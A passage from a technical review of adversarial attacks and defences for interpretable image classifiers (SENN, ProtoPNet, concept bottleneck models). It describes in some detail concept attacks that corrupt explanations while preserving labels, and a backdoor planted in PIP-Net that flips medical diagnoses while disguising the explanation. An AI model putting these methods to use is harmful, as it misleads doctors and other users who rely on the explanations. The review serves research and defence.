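As a control, Georgiades and colleagues tested an ordinary convolutional network of nearly identical size. Its internal features had a similarity of 0.990 under PGD, so the high figures are not unique to SENN, as they acknowledge. They had trained their SENN without its stability penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the stable coefficients.

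### Why a label attack is a weak test

The two experiments do not conflict, because they searched for different things.

| | Zheng and colleagues, SENN | Georgiades and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the attack | another digit's concepts, same label | a wrong label |
| Largest change per pixel | 30% of the range, or about 9% if normalised | 1.6% of the range |
| Label after the attack | unchanged | wrong for about 97% of inputs under PGD |
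| Measure of concept change | distance, compared with clean images | cosine similarity, no clean comparison |

All three attacks on the firmware network maximise the classification loss, so changing the concepts is useful only if it raises that loss. In the earlier knee example, where the output is the sum of two concept scores, a label attack has to change the sum, so it pushes both scores up or both down. Swapping the scores would ruin the explanation but leave the sum the same, so a label attack does not search for that swap.

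Even if a label attack moves the concepts only slightly, a concept attack with the same budget might move them much further. To test this, Georgiades and colleagues would need to run PGD on their network with an objective like that of Zheng and colleagues. They warn that an attacker who adapts to the stability measure might be able to manipulate it. They propose using the measure to flag inputs where the prediction changes while the concepts stay stable. This would not catch a concept attack, which changes the concepts while the prediction stays the same.

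Some label attacks seem to disturb the concepts more than others. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared the concepts extracted from the hidden layers of ordinary image classifiers before and after several label attacks. The attacks changed the concepts in all but rare cases, and C&W, the attack with the smallest perturbations, changed the fewest.

An attacker can also seek a wrong label while deliberately keeping the concept predictions unchanged. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes a version of PGD that does this by checking which concept predictions are close to flipping, then suppressing or reversing the pixel changes that would flip them. The paper calls this an "adversarial concept attack", which is confusing because it is the converse of the concept attacks of Zheng and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on the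 Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes the attacks more clearly, by whether the input perturbation targets the task label or the concepts.

### Other tests of SENN

Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025), in *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, used FGSM on 1,000 MNIST images to attack the parts of a five-concept SENN separately. Their attack on the concept encoder maximises the autoencoder's reconstruction error and doesn't directly target the concepts. It also doesn't try to preserve the label, and they report the resulting accuracy, not the change in the concepts. Accuracy fell steadily as this attack grew stronger, whereas attacking the coefficient network had little effect on accuracy until the perturbation budget reached about half the pixel range.

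They also concluded that SENN is fairly robust compared with other networks. It kept 97% accuracy at a budget of 25/255 under their most damaging combined attack, while an ordinary convolutional network in an earlier study fell to 30% under FGSM. But whenever they perturbed the image itself, they followed the gradient of a reconstruction error, which is a poor way to cause misclassification. Georgiades and colleagues attacked the classification loss of both their networks and found SENN less robust than the ordinary network. Under PGD at the largest budget, SENN kept 3% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 46%.

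Researchers still test explainable models by accuracy alone. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) applied label attacks to a part-prototype network that reads ballots. It mentions the hypothesis that such networks might be harder to attack because the attacker would also have to manipulate the explanation. The network was as vulnerable as conventional ones when measured by accuracy. The experiment does not establish how the attacks affected the prototypes, and an attacker who only wants to change a vote does not need to make the explanation convincing.

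## Attack and repair experiments on part-prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) attacked ProtoPNet's prototypes directly, whereas the ballot experiment had targeted only the label. After small changes to a photograph, the network still classified the species correctly but matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach.

### Closeness in the latent space

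ProtoPNet's backbone, an ordinary image network such as ResNet-34, outputs a vector of 128 or 256 numbers between 0 and 1 for each grid cell. Each prototype is a vector of the same length, and the space of these vectors is called the latent space. The similarity score depends only on the distance d between a cell's vector and the prototype. With the logarithmic formula given earlier and a negligible c, the score is 0.7 at a distance of 1 and about 4 at a distance of 0.14. The network shows the user where the best match is by enlarging the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest values.

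Two training penalties shape the latent space. One pulls at least one cell of every training image towards a prototype of its own species, and the other pushes all the image's cells away from the prototypes of other species. Both penalties use species labels but not human judgements of which patches look alike, so any feature that helps to separate the species can bring two patches together. The picture that represents a prototype is a patch from a photograph, but other patches near it in the latent space may look nothing like it.

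Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanation makes sense only if the network gives two patches a high similarity exactly when a person would find them alike. They ran one experiment on CUB-200-2011 for each direction of this condition.

### A bird's head on its stomach

For the first experiment they trained three ProtoPNets, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. The attacker takes a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place. Call the cells of that match S, and the cells to which the attacker wants to move it T. PGD then maximises

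(average similarity to the prototype over T) − (average similarity to the prototype over S)

The L∞ budget was 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range and roughly a tenth of the 0.3 that Zheng and colleagues used on digits. PGD ran for 40 steps and perturbed only the patches that mattered for the two similarities. In the published examples, all of which kept their correct label, the box moves to an absurd place, often with a score above 4, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as very high.

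The objective has no term to preserve the label. Such a term is hardly necessary because the classification head receives each prototype's highest score but not the cell where it occurred. If the match moves from the bird's head to its stomach and stays equally strong, the classification head receives the same score as before.

This matters for the defences that Zheng and colleagues proposed, because a small Lipschitz constant for the concept scores does not keep the box in place. Suppose a prototype scores 3.00 on the bird's head and 2.99 on its wing. A perturbation that lowers the head's score by 0.01 and raises the wing's by 0.01 moves the box to the wing, although the highest score is still 3.00. If every cell's score has Lipschitz constant K, the highest-scoring cell is guaranteed to stay the highest only if it leads all the others by more than 2Kε. A guarantee for this kind of explanation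 must therefore cover the margin between cells as well as the scores.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the attack on 200 correctly classified test images, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. They counted a success if they could make any one of the five score higher on another patch than on its original one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the images with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This is a lenient count, since one prototype in five is enough, the new patch may be right next to the old one, and the criterion doesn't include the label. The figures show that matches are easy to move, but not how often a prototype of one body part, such as a head, ends up matching a different one, such as a stomach.

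### Adversarial training and its price

Hoffmann and colleagues then retrained both ResNet versions with fast adversarial training, which perturbs each training image with a single FGSM step from a random starting point instead of running PGD. The budget was again 8/255. They noted that this would not obviously help, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its labels correct under noise, and the labels had not been the problem.

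| Backbone | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a label attack | Success of the prototype attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Both test attacks used PGD at 8/255, with 10 steps against the label and 40 against the prototypes.

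Retraining cut the success rate of the prototype attack by about two thirds with ResNet-18 and slightly more with ResNet-34. With 200 images, chance can't explain a drop of this size. Retraining also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the retrained networks misclassify more than 40% of the birds. The comparison slightly favours the retrained networks, because each network was attacked only on images it had classified correctly.

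The label depends on the image only through the prototype scores, which is probably why training against label attacks helped at all. To keep the label correct under noise, the backbone has to hold those scores fairly steady. This protects the explanation only indirectly. Hoffmann and colleagues did not try the direct approach of running the prototype attack during training.

Nauta and Seifert credit another training method with making ProtoPNet more robust to attack, a regularisation mechanism from Nakka and Salzmann's 2020 paper *Towards Robust Fine-Grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*. Nauta and Seifert give it one sentence, without figures, and don't specify whether the attacks targeted the label or the prototypes. The target matters because separating the features of different classes, as the title proposes, could have the same drawback as SPECTRA's stability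 loss and give an attacker more room to change the explanation.

### Compression as a hidden cue

In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of an attacker or random noise. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality. A person barely notices the difference, and something similar could easily happen by accident if the images of some classes came from a different source. After training, they took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the highest-scoring prototype for each, and then fed in the uncompressed originals.

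In the published examples, that prototype's score dropped sharply, although the two versions of the photograph look almost the same. Other prototypes also took over the top places in the ranking. Accuracy fell from 80–82% on test images compressed in the same way as the training images to 45–50% on the originals.

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so the whole loss in accuracy comes from the compressed species. If the networks were equally accurate on both groups of species before compression, their accuracy on the compressed species fell to roughly 10% with the two ResNets and 18% with VGG-19. In most cases, then, the label changed along with the explanation.

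The experiment shows that ProtoPNet's explanation can conceal what the network relies on. A user saw one bird part matched to another and could not tell that the match depended on compression artefacts. The artefacts were a useful cue because they narrowed the choice to half of the species. With them, all three networks scored higher than the versions trained on ordinary photographs, which reached between 76% and 80%.

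To repair this, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so that compression no longer gave any information about the label. Accuracy was then between 76% and 78% on the original photographs and between 75% and 77% on the partly compressed set. They write that both of their repairs reduce accuracy, but this one lowered it only slightly. Compared with ordinary training, ResNet-34 lost 1.9 points on the original photographs, and the other two networks were practically unchanged. The prototype scores also became much less erratic, although some of the problem remained, and the evidence for this improvement is only three photographs, one for each backbone.

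PIP-Net, a later part-prototype network, makes this kind of augmentation central to its training. A term in its loss rewards the network for giving two randomly altered copies of an image the same prototype scores. Unlike SENN's stability penalty, this term acts directly on the concept encoder h. However, it makes explanations stable under typical alterations, not necessarily under the worst one, which an attacker would look for.

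### How often a prototype changes place

To measure how common the problem is, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed a stability score in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. It uses the body parts annotated in CUB-200-2011, such as the back, the breast and the eye. For every prototype and every test image of its species, they draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the best match and list which of the 15 annotated parts lie inside. They then add noise to the image and repeat the process. The score is the share of cases in which the two lists are identical.

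The main results of Huang and colleagues use random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, not an attack. ProtoPNet scored between 54% and 60% across five backbones, so the noise changed the body parts in the box in at least 40% of cases. Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial noise, using PGD to disturb the similarity maps, and report results consistent with those for random noise. They presumably mean that the networks ranked in the same order, since noise chosen to do damage should do more harm than random noise.

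The stability score counts a prototype as unstable if its box shifts by only a few pixels and loses the bird's eye, but as stable even if its similarity falls sharply, as long as its box stays in place. It also doesn't measure whether the network finds the same prototypes. Nauta and Seifert describe a study that cropped and rotated test images. In that study, ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, kept the same prototypes, while ProtoPNet did not. Yet ProtoTree had the worst stability scores in Huang and colleagues' comparison, between 20% and 29%.

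ProtoPNet's boxes are unreliable even without noise. Huang and colleagues call a prototype consistent if at least one body part falls inside its box in at least 80% of the test images of its species. Only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes met this standard.

They attributed these failures to two causes and added a module for each:

- Deep layers of a network lose track of where things are in the image. The shallow-deep feature alignment module computes how similar every pair of grid cells is, once in a shallow layer and once in the deepest, and penalises large differences between the two sets of similarities.
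- In ProtoPNet, a prototype of one species also counts against the others. A prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing therefore has to ignore the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow. The score aggregation module lets each prototype count only towards its own species.

With both modules, the stability score on ResNet-34 was 72.1%, against 53.8% for ProtoPNet, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 84.0%. Most of the stability gain came from changes that Huang and colleagues made to ProtoPNet before adding the modules, which alone raised the score to 66.3%. They changed the similarity function, added a loss that makes the prototypes of one species differ from each other, and adjusted some training settings. On VGG-19, the full network scored only 63.5%, against 60.4% for ProtoPNet.

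None of the added losses compares an image with a perturbed copy, so the training is not designed to limit how far an attacker can move a match. The improvement under random noise is real, but it should not be treated as a defence against an attacker. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) also object that this network skips the step that replaces each prototype with a real training patch, which leaves it unclear what picture the user should see.

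### Pixels outside the box

The box itself can mislead users about which parts of the photograph affect the score. Each grid cell depends on a region called its receptive field, which is the whole image in most of the backbones used for these networks. The lowest average that Carmichael and colleagues found among earlier designs was about 70% of the image, for VGG-19. A user who sees a small box around a bird's head will naturally assume that the score depends only on the head, when it may also depend on leaves in a far corner.

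Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much these other pixels matter. For each photograph, they took the highest-scoring prototype, drew its box, and used PGD to reduce its score by changing only pixels outside the box. If the explanation were accurate, these changes would not lower the score. The attack took 40 steps of 0.01 and could change a pixel value by up to 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly 13 times the change Hoffmann and colleagues allowed, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

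Their remedy combines masking augmentation with an alignment loss. Masking augmentation fills up to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The alignment loss penalises any difference between a prototype's similarity map for the original image and its map for a copy with everything outside the prototype's most active region blacked out. The table gives the results for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone.

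| Training | Change in box location | Fall in the prototype's score | Places lost to other species' prototypes | Accuracy before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| masking only | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.8 | 78.6%, 77.0% |
| masking and alignment loss | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |

The change in location is 0% if the old and new boxes coincide and 100% if they don't overlap.

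Masking alone brought most of the improvement in the scores and the ranking, and it raised clean accuracy by about 2 points. The alignment loss helped keep the box in place but made training about 40% slower. The remedy hardly improved ProtoPool, a variant in which species share prototypes. Its change in box location fell from 31.8% to 30.0%.

The most robust network before any repair was TesNet, whose top prototype lost only 3.4% of its score. Removing TesNet's special training losses made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its robustness comes from its similarity function, which projects a patch's vector onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance. Part of this advantage may come from the units of the scores. ProtoPNet's logarithm is very steep near zero, so its score falls by about 18% if d grows from 0.14 to 0.20, a small change in a 128-dimensional space where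 distances can be as large as 11. But TesNet's top prototype also lost fewer places in the ranking of prototypes (2.9, compared with 13.5 for ProtoPNet), which doesn't depend on units.

This remedy would probably do little to stop the attack of Hoffmann and colleagues. Sacha and colleagues' attacker tries to lower a prototype's highest score and gains nothing by raising its score elsewhere, so any movement of the box is a side effect. An attacker who wants the network to find a head on a stomach adds noise to the stomach, and the alignment loss never trains the network against that kind of noise. Running the stomach attack on the repaired networks would settle the question.

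Carmichael and colleagues reduced the receptive field in their PixPNet by taking the grid from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each cell depends on a smaller part of the photograph. An algorithm computes exactly which pixels each cell depends on, and the explanation shows that region instead of an enlarged similarity map. They also simplified the head, which only adds up the ten prototype scores of each species.

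A smaller receptive field lowers accuracy somewhat. In one version of PixPNet, based on VGG-13, a cell depends on 9.7% of the image on average, and the network reached 75.3% accuracy on birds. Another version, whose cells depend on the entire image, reached 81.8%. But PixPNet provides a modest guarantee that none of the training methods can give, since changing pixels outside a cell's receptive field cannot affect that cell's score. An attacker can still put all of the noise inside the receptive field, where the guarantee does not apply.

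Carmichael and colleagues measured PixPNet's stability with Huang and colleagues' score, using only random noise. The version with the 9.7% receptive field scored 45.0%, and the version whose cells depend on the whole image scored 64.7%. Carmichael and colleagues call the decrease marginal, but nearly 20 points is a lot on this scale, and 45.0% is below every result for ProtoPNet in the earlier comparison. A later section discusses a 2026 comparison that covers PixPNet's behaviour under attack.

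However, these figures may depend more on how the box is drawn than on the features. Carmichael and colleagues also scored eight versions of PixPNet with ProtoPNet's older method of locating a match. All eight scored between 40% and 48%, including the two with receptive fields of about 70%, which had scored over 64% with the new method. The networks and their similarity scores were the same, so the difference must come from how each method converts a grid cell into a region of the photograph. It is therefore doubtful whether a large receptive field makes the prototypes themselves any more stable.

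### Tampering with the model

All of the experiments so far changed the images, either at test time or, with JPEG compression, in the training set as well. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) consider an attacker who can change the network itself. One of their two attacks replaces the prototypes, and the other plants a backdoor.

The first attack targets ProtoViT, a part-prototype network with a vision transformer as its backbone. Like ProtoPNet, it replaces each learned prototype with the nearest patch from the training images. Baniecki and Biecek instead used the nearest patch in the latent space from photographs of cars, then fine-tuned the network's last layer. Accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best backbone, but from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. The altered network's explanation for classifying a bird as a least auklet is mainly that its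 eye resembles a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that good accuracy is no evidence that prototypes mean anything, and the experiment supports this. The experiment is weaker evidence that the similarities themselves are meaningless. ProtoViT has 2,000 prototypes for 200 species, and a patch's similarities to that many varied prototypes may contain enough information for the last layer to identify the bird, whatever the prototypes depict. Some matches also make visual sense, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork.

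Anyone who looks at the explanations will notice the cars, so a more practical attacker would use other birds. Baniecki and Biecek tried this with 2,044 photographs from 13 species that are not in the dataset. The resulting prototypes look plausible to anyone who can't tell the species apart, and accuracy with the best backbone was 85.6%.

The second attack plants a backdoor in PIP-Net, which has no replacement step to exploit. The attacker fine-tunes the network on images with a small patch in one corner and the opposite label, so that any image with such a patch later gets the wrong diagnosis. In the "disguising" version, the attacker also trains the network to give the patched image nearly the same explanation as the clean one, by adapting the loss that PIP-Net uses to keep explanations stable under augmentation. In the "red herring" version, the explanation also changes, to support the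 false diagnosis.

Baniecki and Biecek tested both attacks on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones, using four patches placed in random corners. The attacks changed the labels of about 85% of the marked images and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 5 points. For skin lesions with a ResNet-18 backbone, the disguising attack changed 87.8% of labels, while clean accuracy fell from 86.3% to 84.3%. The loss measuring the mismatch between the original and altered networks' explanations was 1.75 for clean images and 2.19 for marked ones. As in the firmware experiment, a fairly small shift was evidently enough to change the label.

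The disguising attack is the reverse of a concept attack, since it changes the label and preserves the explanation. Adversarial training or a Lipschitz bound limits how much small changes to an image can affect a given network, but someone who can rewrite the network afterwards can undo both. Defending against tampering therefore requires controlling who can alter the training data and the weights, and inspecting the prototypes before use.

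Baniecki and Biecek argue that CBMs are safer in this respect because their concepts have names and labels that an attacker can't simply swap for pictures of cars, and because a doctor could compare the named concepts with the image. They did not test this argument. The poisoning attack CAT, which plants a trigger through a CBM's concept labels, suggests that named concepts alone don't make a CBM safe.

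## Training the concept encoder to resist attack

Adversarial training against label attacks made ProtoPNet's prototypes more stable, but only as a side effect. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues suggested the more direct remedy of training against concept attacks. Sinha and colleagues designed three attacks to measure the vulnerability of CBMs, then tried this training on them.

### Erasure, introduction and confounding

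The attacks differ in which concepts they target:

- An erasure attack picks one concept that is present and pushes its probability below the threshold of 0.5. Sinha and colleagues repeat it for every present concept in the image.
- An introduction attack raises the scores of the absent concepts.
- A confounding attack removes present concepts and introduces absent ones with a single perturbation.

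Each attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum of two terms. One measures how far the targeted concept scores have moved in the desired direction, and the other favors keeping the image's original label. Each step changes every pixel by 0.0001. Erasure attacks run for at most 1,000 steps, and the other two run for at most 5,000.

The L∞ budgets are 30 for digits, 0.2 for birds and 10 for knees. The attack algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so 30 and 10 are presumably levels out of 255, or about 12% and 4% of the range. If the bird budget uses the 0-to-1 scale, it is 20% of the range, which is more than six times what Hoffmann and colleagues allowed on the same photographs, and many people would notice a change that large.

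The knee concepts are continuous measurements, so they are not simply present or absent. Sinha and colleagues therefore count an erasure as successful if it changes the concept's value by more than 2, and they leave out the introduction attack.

### Robust Concept Learning

Their defence, Robust Concept Learning (RCL), is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with concept labels in place of the class label. Each round of training has an inner loop and an outer step. The inner loop starts from a copy x̃ of the training image x and repeatedly changes it to make the concept encoder h more wrong:

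x̃ ← x̃ + s · sign(∇ error(h(x̃), c))

Here c is the vector of true concept labels and s is the step size. The copy has to stay within the budget around x. The outer step then updates the weights of the network to reduce the sum

w₁ · (label error on x) + w₂ · (concept error on x) + w₃ · (concept error on x̃)

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary joint training. The third trains h to give the correct concepts for the misleading image that the inner loop finds. Sinha and colleagues think of this as filling gaps in the data. A few thousand photographs cannot show black wings on birds of every size and shape, and an attacker can exploit the missing combinations.

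RCL also changes the order of training. For the first half of the epochs, the head stays frozen and h learns from the concept errors alone. In the second half, the whole network trains on both concept and label errors at a lower learning rate. Sinha and colleagues call this hybrid training and hoped it would combine the more accurate concepts of sequential training with the more accurate labels of joint training. They also ran the hybrid schedule without attacked images, and RCL with a joint schedule, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the schedule from that of the attacks.

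The paper's main text defines the third term as the concept error on x̃, as above, but the pseudocode in the appendix uses the label error. With the label error, RCL would teach the network to keep its label on images with disturbed concepts, and the concepts would benefit only indirectly, as ProtoPNet's prototypes did. The results suggest that the experiments used the concept error, but do not prove it.

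### Results on digits, birds and knees

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each dataset. They skipped images with a wrong label and those whose concepts were predicted poorly before the attack (at most 60% correct, or an error of at least 0.6 for knee images). The table shows the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knees |
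|---|---|---|---|
| joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| RCL, joint schedule | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| RCL, hybrid schedule | 18% | 23% | 1% |

When the model had no defence, an attacker could erase about half to two thirds of the concepts without changing the label. RCL with the hybrid schedule cut this by roughly two thirds on bird images, by almost three quarters on digits and to almost zero on knee images. Nearly all of the reduction came from training on attacked images, since the hybrid schedule alone left success rates above 50%.

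As a baseline, Sinha and colleagues removed the concept term from their attack on the joint networks, leaving a standard label attack. This erased 4% of the digit concepts, 1% of the bird concepts and none of the knee concepts. The attack that targeted concepts erased more than 60% in the same networks, so a label attack can make very fragile concepts look safe. The firmware experiment discussed earlier has this weakness.

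For the introduction attack, the next table gives the number of added concepts as a percentage of the number originally present, which can exceed 100%. For the confounding attack on digits and birds, it gives the Jaccard similarity between the concept sets before and after the attack (the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either). For knees, it gives the average change in a concept's value.

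| Training | Introduced, digits | Introduced, birds | Similarity after confounding, digits | Similarity after confounding, birds | Change after confounding, knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joint | 114% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| sequential | 71% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| hybrid | 102% | 31% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| RCL, joint schedule | 18% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.0058 |
| RCL, hybrid schedule | 13% | 23% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.0019 |

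The introduction attacks mostly worked as intended, leaving at least 92% of the original concepts in place. A user would have seen the bird's true features mixed with a number of false ones.

RCL helps less against confounding than against erasure. On the best defended network, the concept sets before and after the attack have a similarity of 0.54, which means they share about 70% of their concepts if they are the same size. An attacker can therefore still replace about three in ten of a bird's concepts, compared with two in three on the joint network without RCL.

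In one case the hybrid schedule did worse than the joint one. With RCL, the introduction attack on birds added 23% with the hybrid schedule and 13% with the joint schedule. I suspect a mistake in the numbers, because the appendix gives 7% for the same hybrid network at the same budget of 0.2, with 61% of the original concepts retained. The appendix lists the same two figures for the confounding attack. For the introduction attack, it gives 12% and 14% at budgets of 0.4 and 0.5, which don't fit with 23% at 0.2, since a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. The comparison between the schedules is therefore unreliable for this attack.

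### The price on clean images

RCL makes the network less accurate on clean, unattacked images, as these errors show. The bird errors are the shares of species and concept predictions that are wrong, and the knee errors are the root mean square errors of the grade and the concepts.

| Training | Birds, label | Birds, concepts | Knees, grade | Knees, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joint | 19% | 13% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
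| sequential | 24% | 7% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| hybrid | 21% | 11% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| RCL, joint schedule | 27% | 19% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RCL, hybrid schedule | 28% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Errors with and without RCL were similar on the digits, where every network got 1% or 2% of the labels and 3% of the concepts wrong. They differed more on the birds, although the appendix describes them as similar. On the hybrid schedule, RCL raised the species error from 21% to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%. Each bird has 112 concepts, so a typical explanation has about 20 wrong concepts instead of 12. Users get these worse explanations even when there is no attack. On the birds, sequential training without any defence gives by far the most accurate concepts.

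On the knee data, RCL made grade predictions slightly worse but concept predictions slightly better. If this result held up, it would be a very good tradeoff for a medical application, but the knee results also have problems.

### Joint against sequential training

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training produces less robust concepts than sequential training. They argue that joint training lets a concept score pick up features that predict the label but are unrelated to the concept, which gives an attacker more features to exploit. On the bird data, the concept error had a weight of only 0.001, so the label error strongly influenced training.

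Joint training may also make it easier for an attacker to keep the label fixed. If a score carries extra information about the species, an attacker can lower it from 0.6 to 0.4, which counts as erasing the concept, while the head still predicts the same species from the exact scores.

The evidence for the conclusion is mixed, however. It is clear for digits, where erasure succeeded on 67% of concepts with joint training and 44% with sequential training. For birds the gap is 10 points, with standard deviations of 7 and 4, and the introduction attack did about equally well against both networks (33% and 30%). But on knees, the confounding attack moved the sequential network's concepts by 1.06 on average, almost twice as far as the joint network's. Sequential training is a sensible choice for its concept accuracy, but its effect on robustness is small compared with RCL's.

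### How hard the attackers tried

A low attack success rate after adversarial training can mean that harmful perturbations have become rare, or that the attack has become worse at finding them. The second can happen through gradient masking, in which training leaves the network with gradients that no longer lead the attacker to perturbations that work. Standard ways to check for this are to restart the attack from many random points, search without gradients, or test the defended network on perturbations that fooled an undefended one. An adaptive attack is a stronger test because it is designed to get around the particular defence.

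Sinha and colleagues report none of these checks. They ran the same attacks on the defended networks as on the others. The attacks follow the defended network's own gradients and have many steps, so they aren't trivial, but they have some weaknesses:

- According to the pseudocode, an attack stops as soon as one pixel reaches the edge of the budget, whereas standard PGD would carry on.
- It also stops if the label changes. A network whose label changes easily can therefore cut attacks short and look more robust than it is.
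- The published settings cannot all be right. With 1,000 steps of 0.0001, an erasure attack can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so it could never use a bird budget of 0.2, let alone a larger one. Yet raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lifted its success on the joint network from 65% to 99%.

Larger budgets are a useful check, because every defence should eventually fail as the budget grows. On birds, erasure against the defended network rose from 23% at a budget of 0.2 to 36% at 0.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square. The attacker also has to keep the species label, which rules out grey squares, but it is still surprising that nearly two thirds of the concepts survived. A stronger attack would probably have erased more of them.

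The knee results are the hardest to believe. On the defended network, erasure succeeded on 1% of concepts at budgets of 10, 15 and 20, while on the undefended network its success rate rose from 62% to 74%. The confounding attack moved the defended network's concepts by an average of 0.0019, about 1/300 as far as it moved those of the joint network without RCL.

The encoder h evidently still distinguishes between knees, because its concept error on clean images is the lowest of the five. That error should be high if the explanation were that h now gives nearly the same scores to every knee.

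That makes the tiny changes stranger. Suppose the budget of 10 is in levels out of 255. Pixels in two X-rays can differ by at most 255 levels, so 26 steps of up to 10 levels can turn any X-ray into any other. If no such step could change the concept scores by more than 0.0019, the scores of any two knees would differ by less than 0.05. So h must be far steeper somewhere between the X-rays than it appears to be around them. Adversarial training aims for roughly this pattern, flat near real images and steep in between, but it would be remarkable to achieve it so completely on unseen test images without losing concept accuracy.

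Masked gradients would explain the figures more easily. However, doubling the budget of the confounding attack raised the average change from 0.0019 to 0.0051, so the gradients are still of some use to the attack. An easy first test would be to apply the perturbations that worked on the undefended knee network to the defended one. Sinha and colleagues also don't report how far the attacks moved the knee grade, which is a continuous number in this network, so it is unclear how well the attacks preserved it.

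I think RCL makes concept attacks considerably harder on digits and birds, because the improvement is large and mostly consistent across attacks. The exact rates are lower bounds on how often an attacker could succeed, so a hospital should not rely on the 1% rate on knees.

### Perturbations the training did not include

*Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an independent check. Li, Zhou and colleagues used the three attack types of Sinha and colleagues on eight concept-based models, with and without adversarial training. Their training and measure of success differ from those of RCL, so the study isn't a replication. They scored each explanation by how well it obeys a set of rules, such as which features go together and which features a species has. A score of 100 means it obeys all of them.

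The paper that introduced the AGAIN defence distinguishes known perturbations, which the designer crafted in advance and trained the model to resist, from unknown ones. The table gives the scores for birds under attacks at the largest budget, 32.

| Model | No attack | Known perturbation | Unknown perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 96.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| CBM with adversarial training | 93.4 | 59.6 | 39.7 |
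| AGAIN | 96.3 | 91.5 | 92.1 |

Adversarial training raised the CBM's score by 20 points against the perturbation it had trained on, but by almost nothing against another. The other seven models gained between 13 and 38 points against perturbations they had trained on, and at most about 2 against others.

This result may count less against RCL than it appears to, because the two kinds of training may not be comparable. RCL reruns its attack throughout training, so the encoder is trained on a new perturbation of every image at every stage. Li and colleagues define a known perturbation as one that the designer has already crafted, and training minimises the difference between the model's outputs with and without it. A network can learn to ignore one such perturbation and remain vulnerable to all the others. Still, the result shows why a defended encoder needs to be tested with attacks unlike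 those used in its training. Sinha and colleagues' attacks all resemble RCL's inner loop, because they follow the sign of a gradient computed from the concept scores.

AGAIN checks the finished explanation against a set of rules instead of training the encoder h to resist attack. For birds, 11,300 rules link a species to a concept and 3,763 link two concepts. If the explanation breaks too many rules, AGAIN switches concepts on or off until the explanation fits the rules better. It assumes throughout that the predicted label is correct.

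The high score in the table is partly circular, because the same rules both correct the explanation and determine its score. A better measure is the share of concepts that match their true labels. This share was 93.9% for AGAIN and 80.4% for the adversarially trained CBM under unknown perturbations at the largest budget.

Even this result depends on the bird dataset, where every bird of a species has the same concept labels. Anyone who knows the species can look up the concepts without seeing the photograph, and AGAIN does something close to this when it repairs an explanation. The repaired explanation for a young bird may therefore include the adult's black wings even if the young bird lacks them. A lookup would help much less in the knee example, because a severity grade does not determine which bone has the spurs. If an attacker changes the label instead, AGAIN would presumably make the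 concepts match the wrong label.

Few others have worked on training h itself. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* includes adversarial training that attacks one randomly chosen attribute at a time, mainly to reduce the damage that an attack on one attribute does to the others. In December 2025, *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* found recent concept-based classifiers vulnerable to concept attacks and still called for more robust ones. The classifiers' architectures included a convolutional network, a vision transformer and the newer Mamba, so changing the backbone has evidently not removed the problem.

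### Consistent concepts without an attacker

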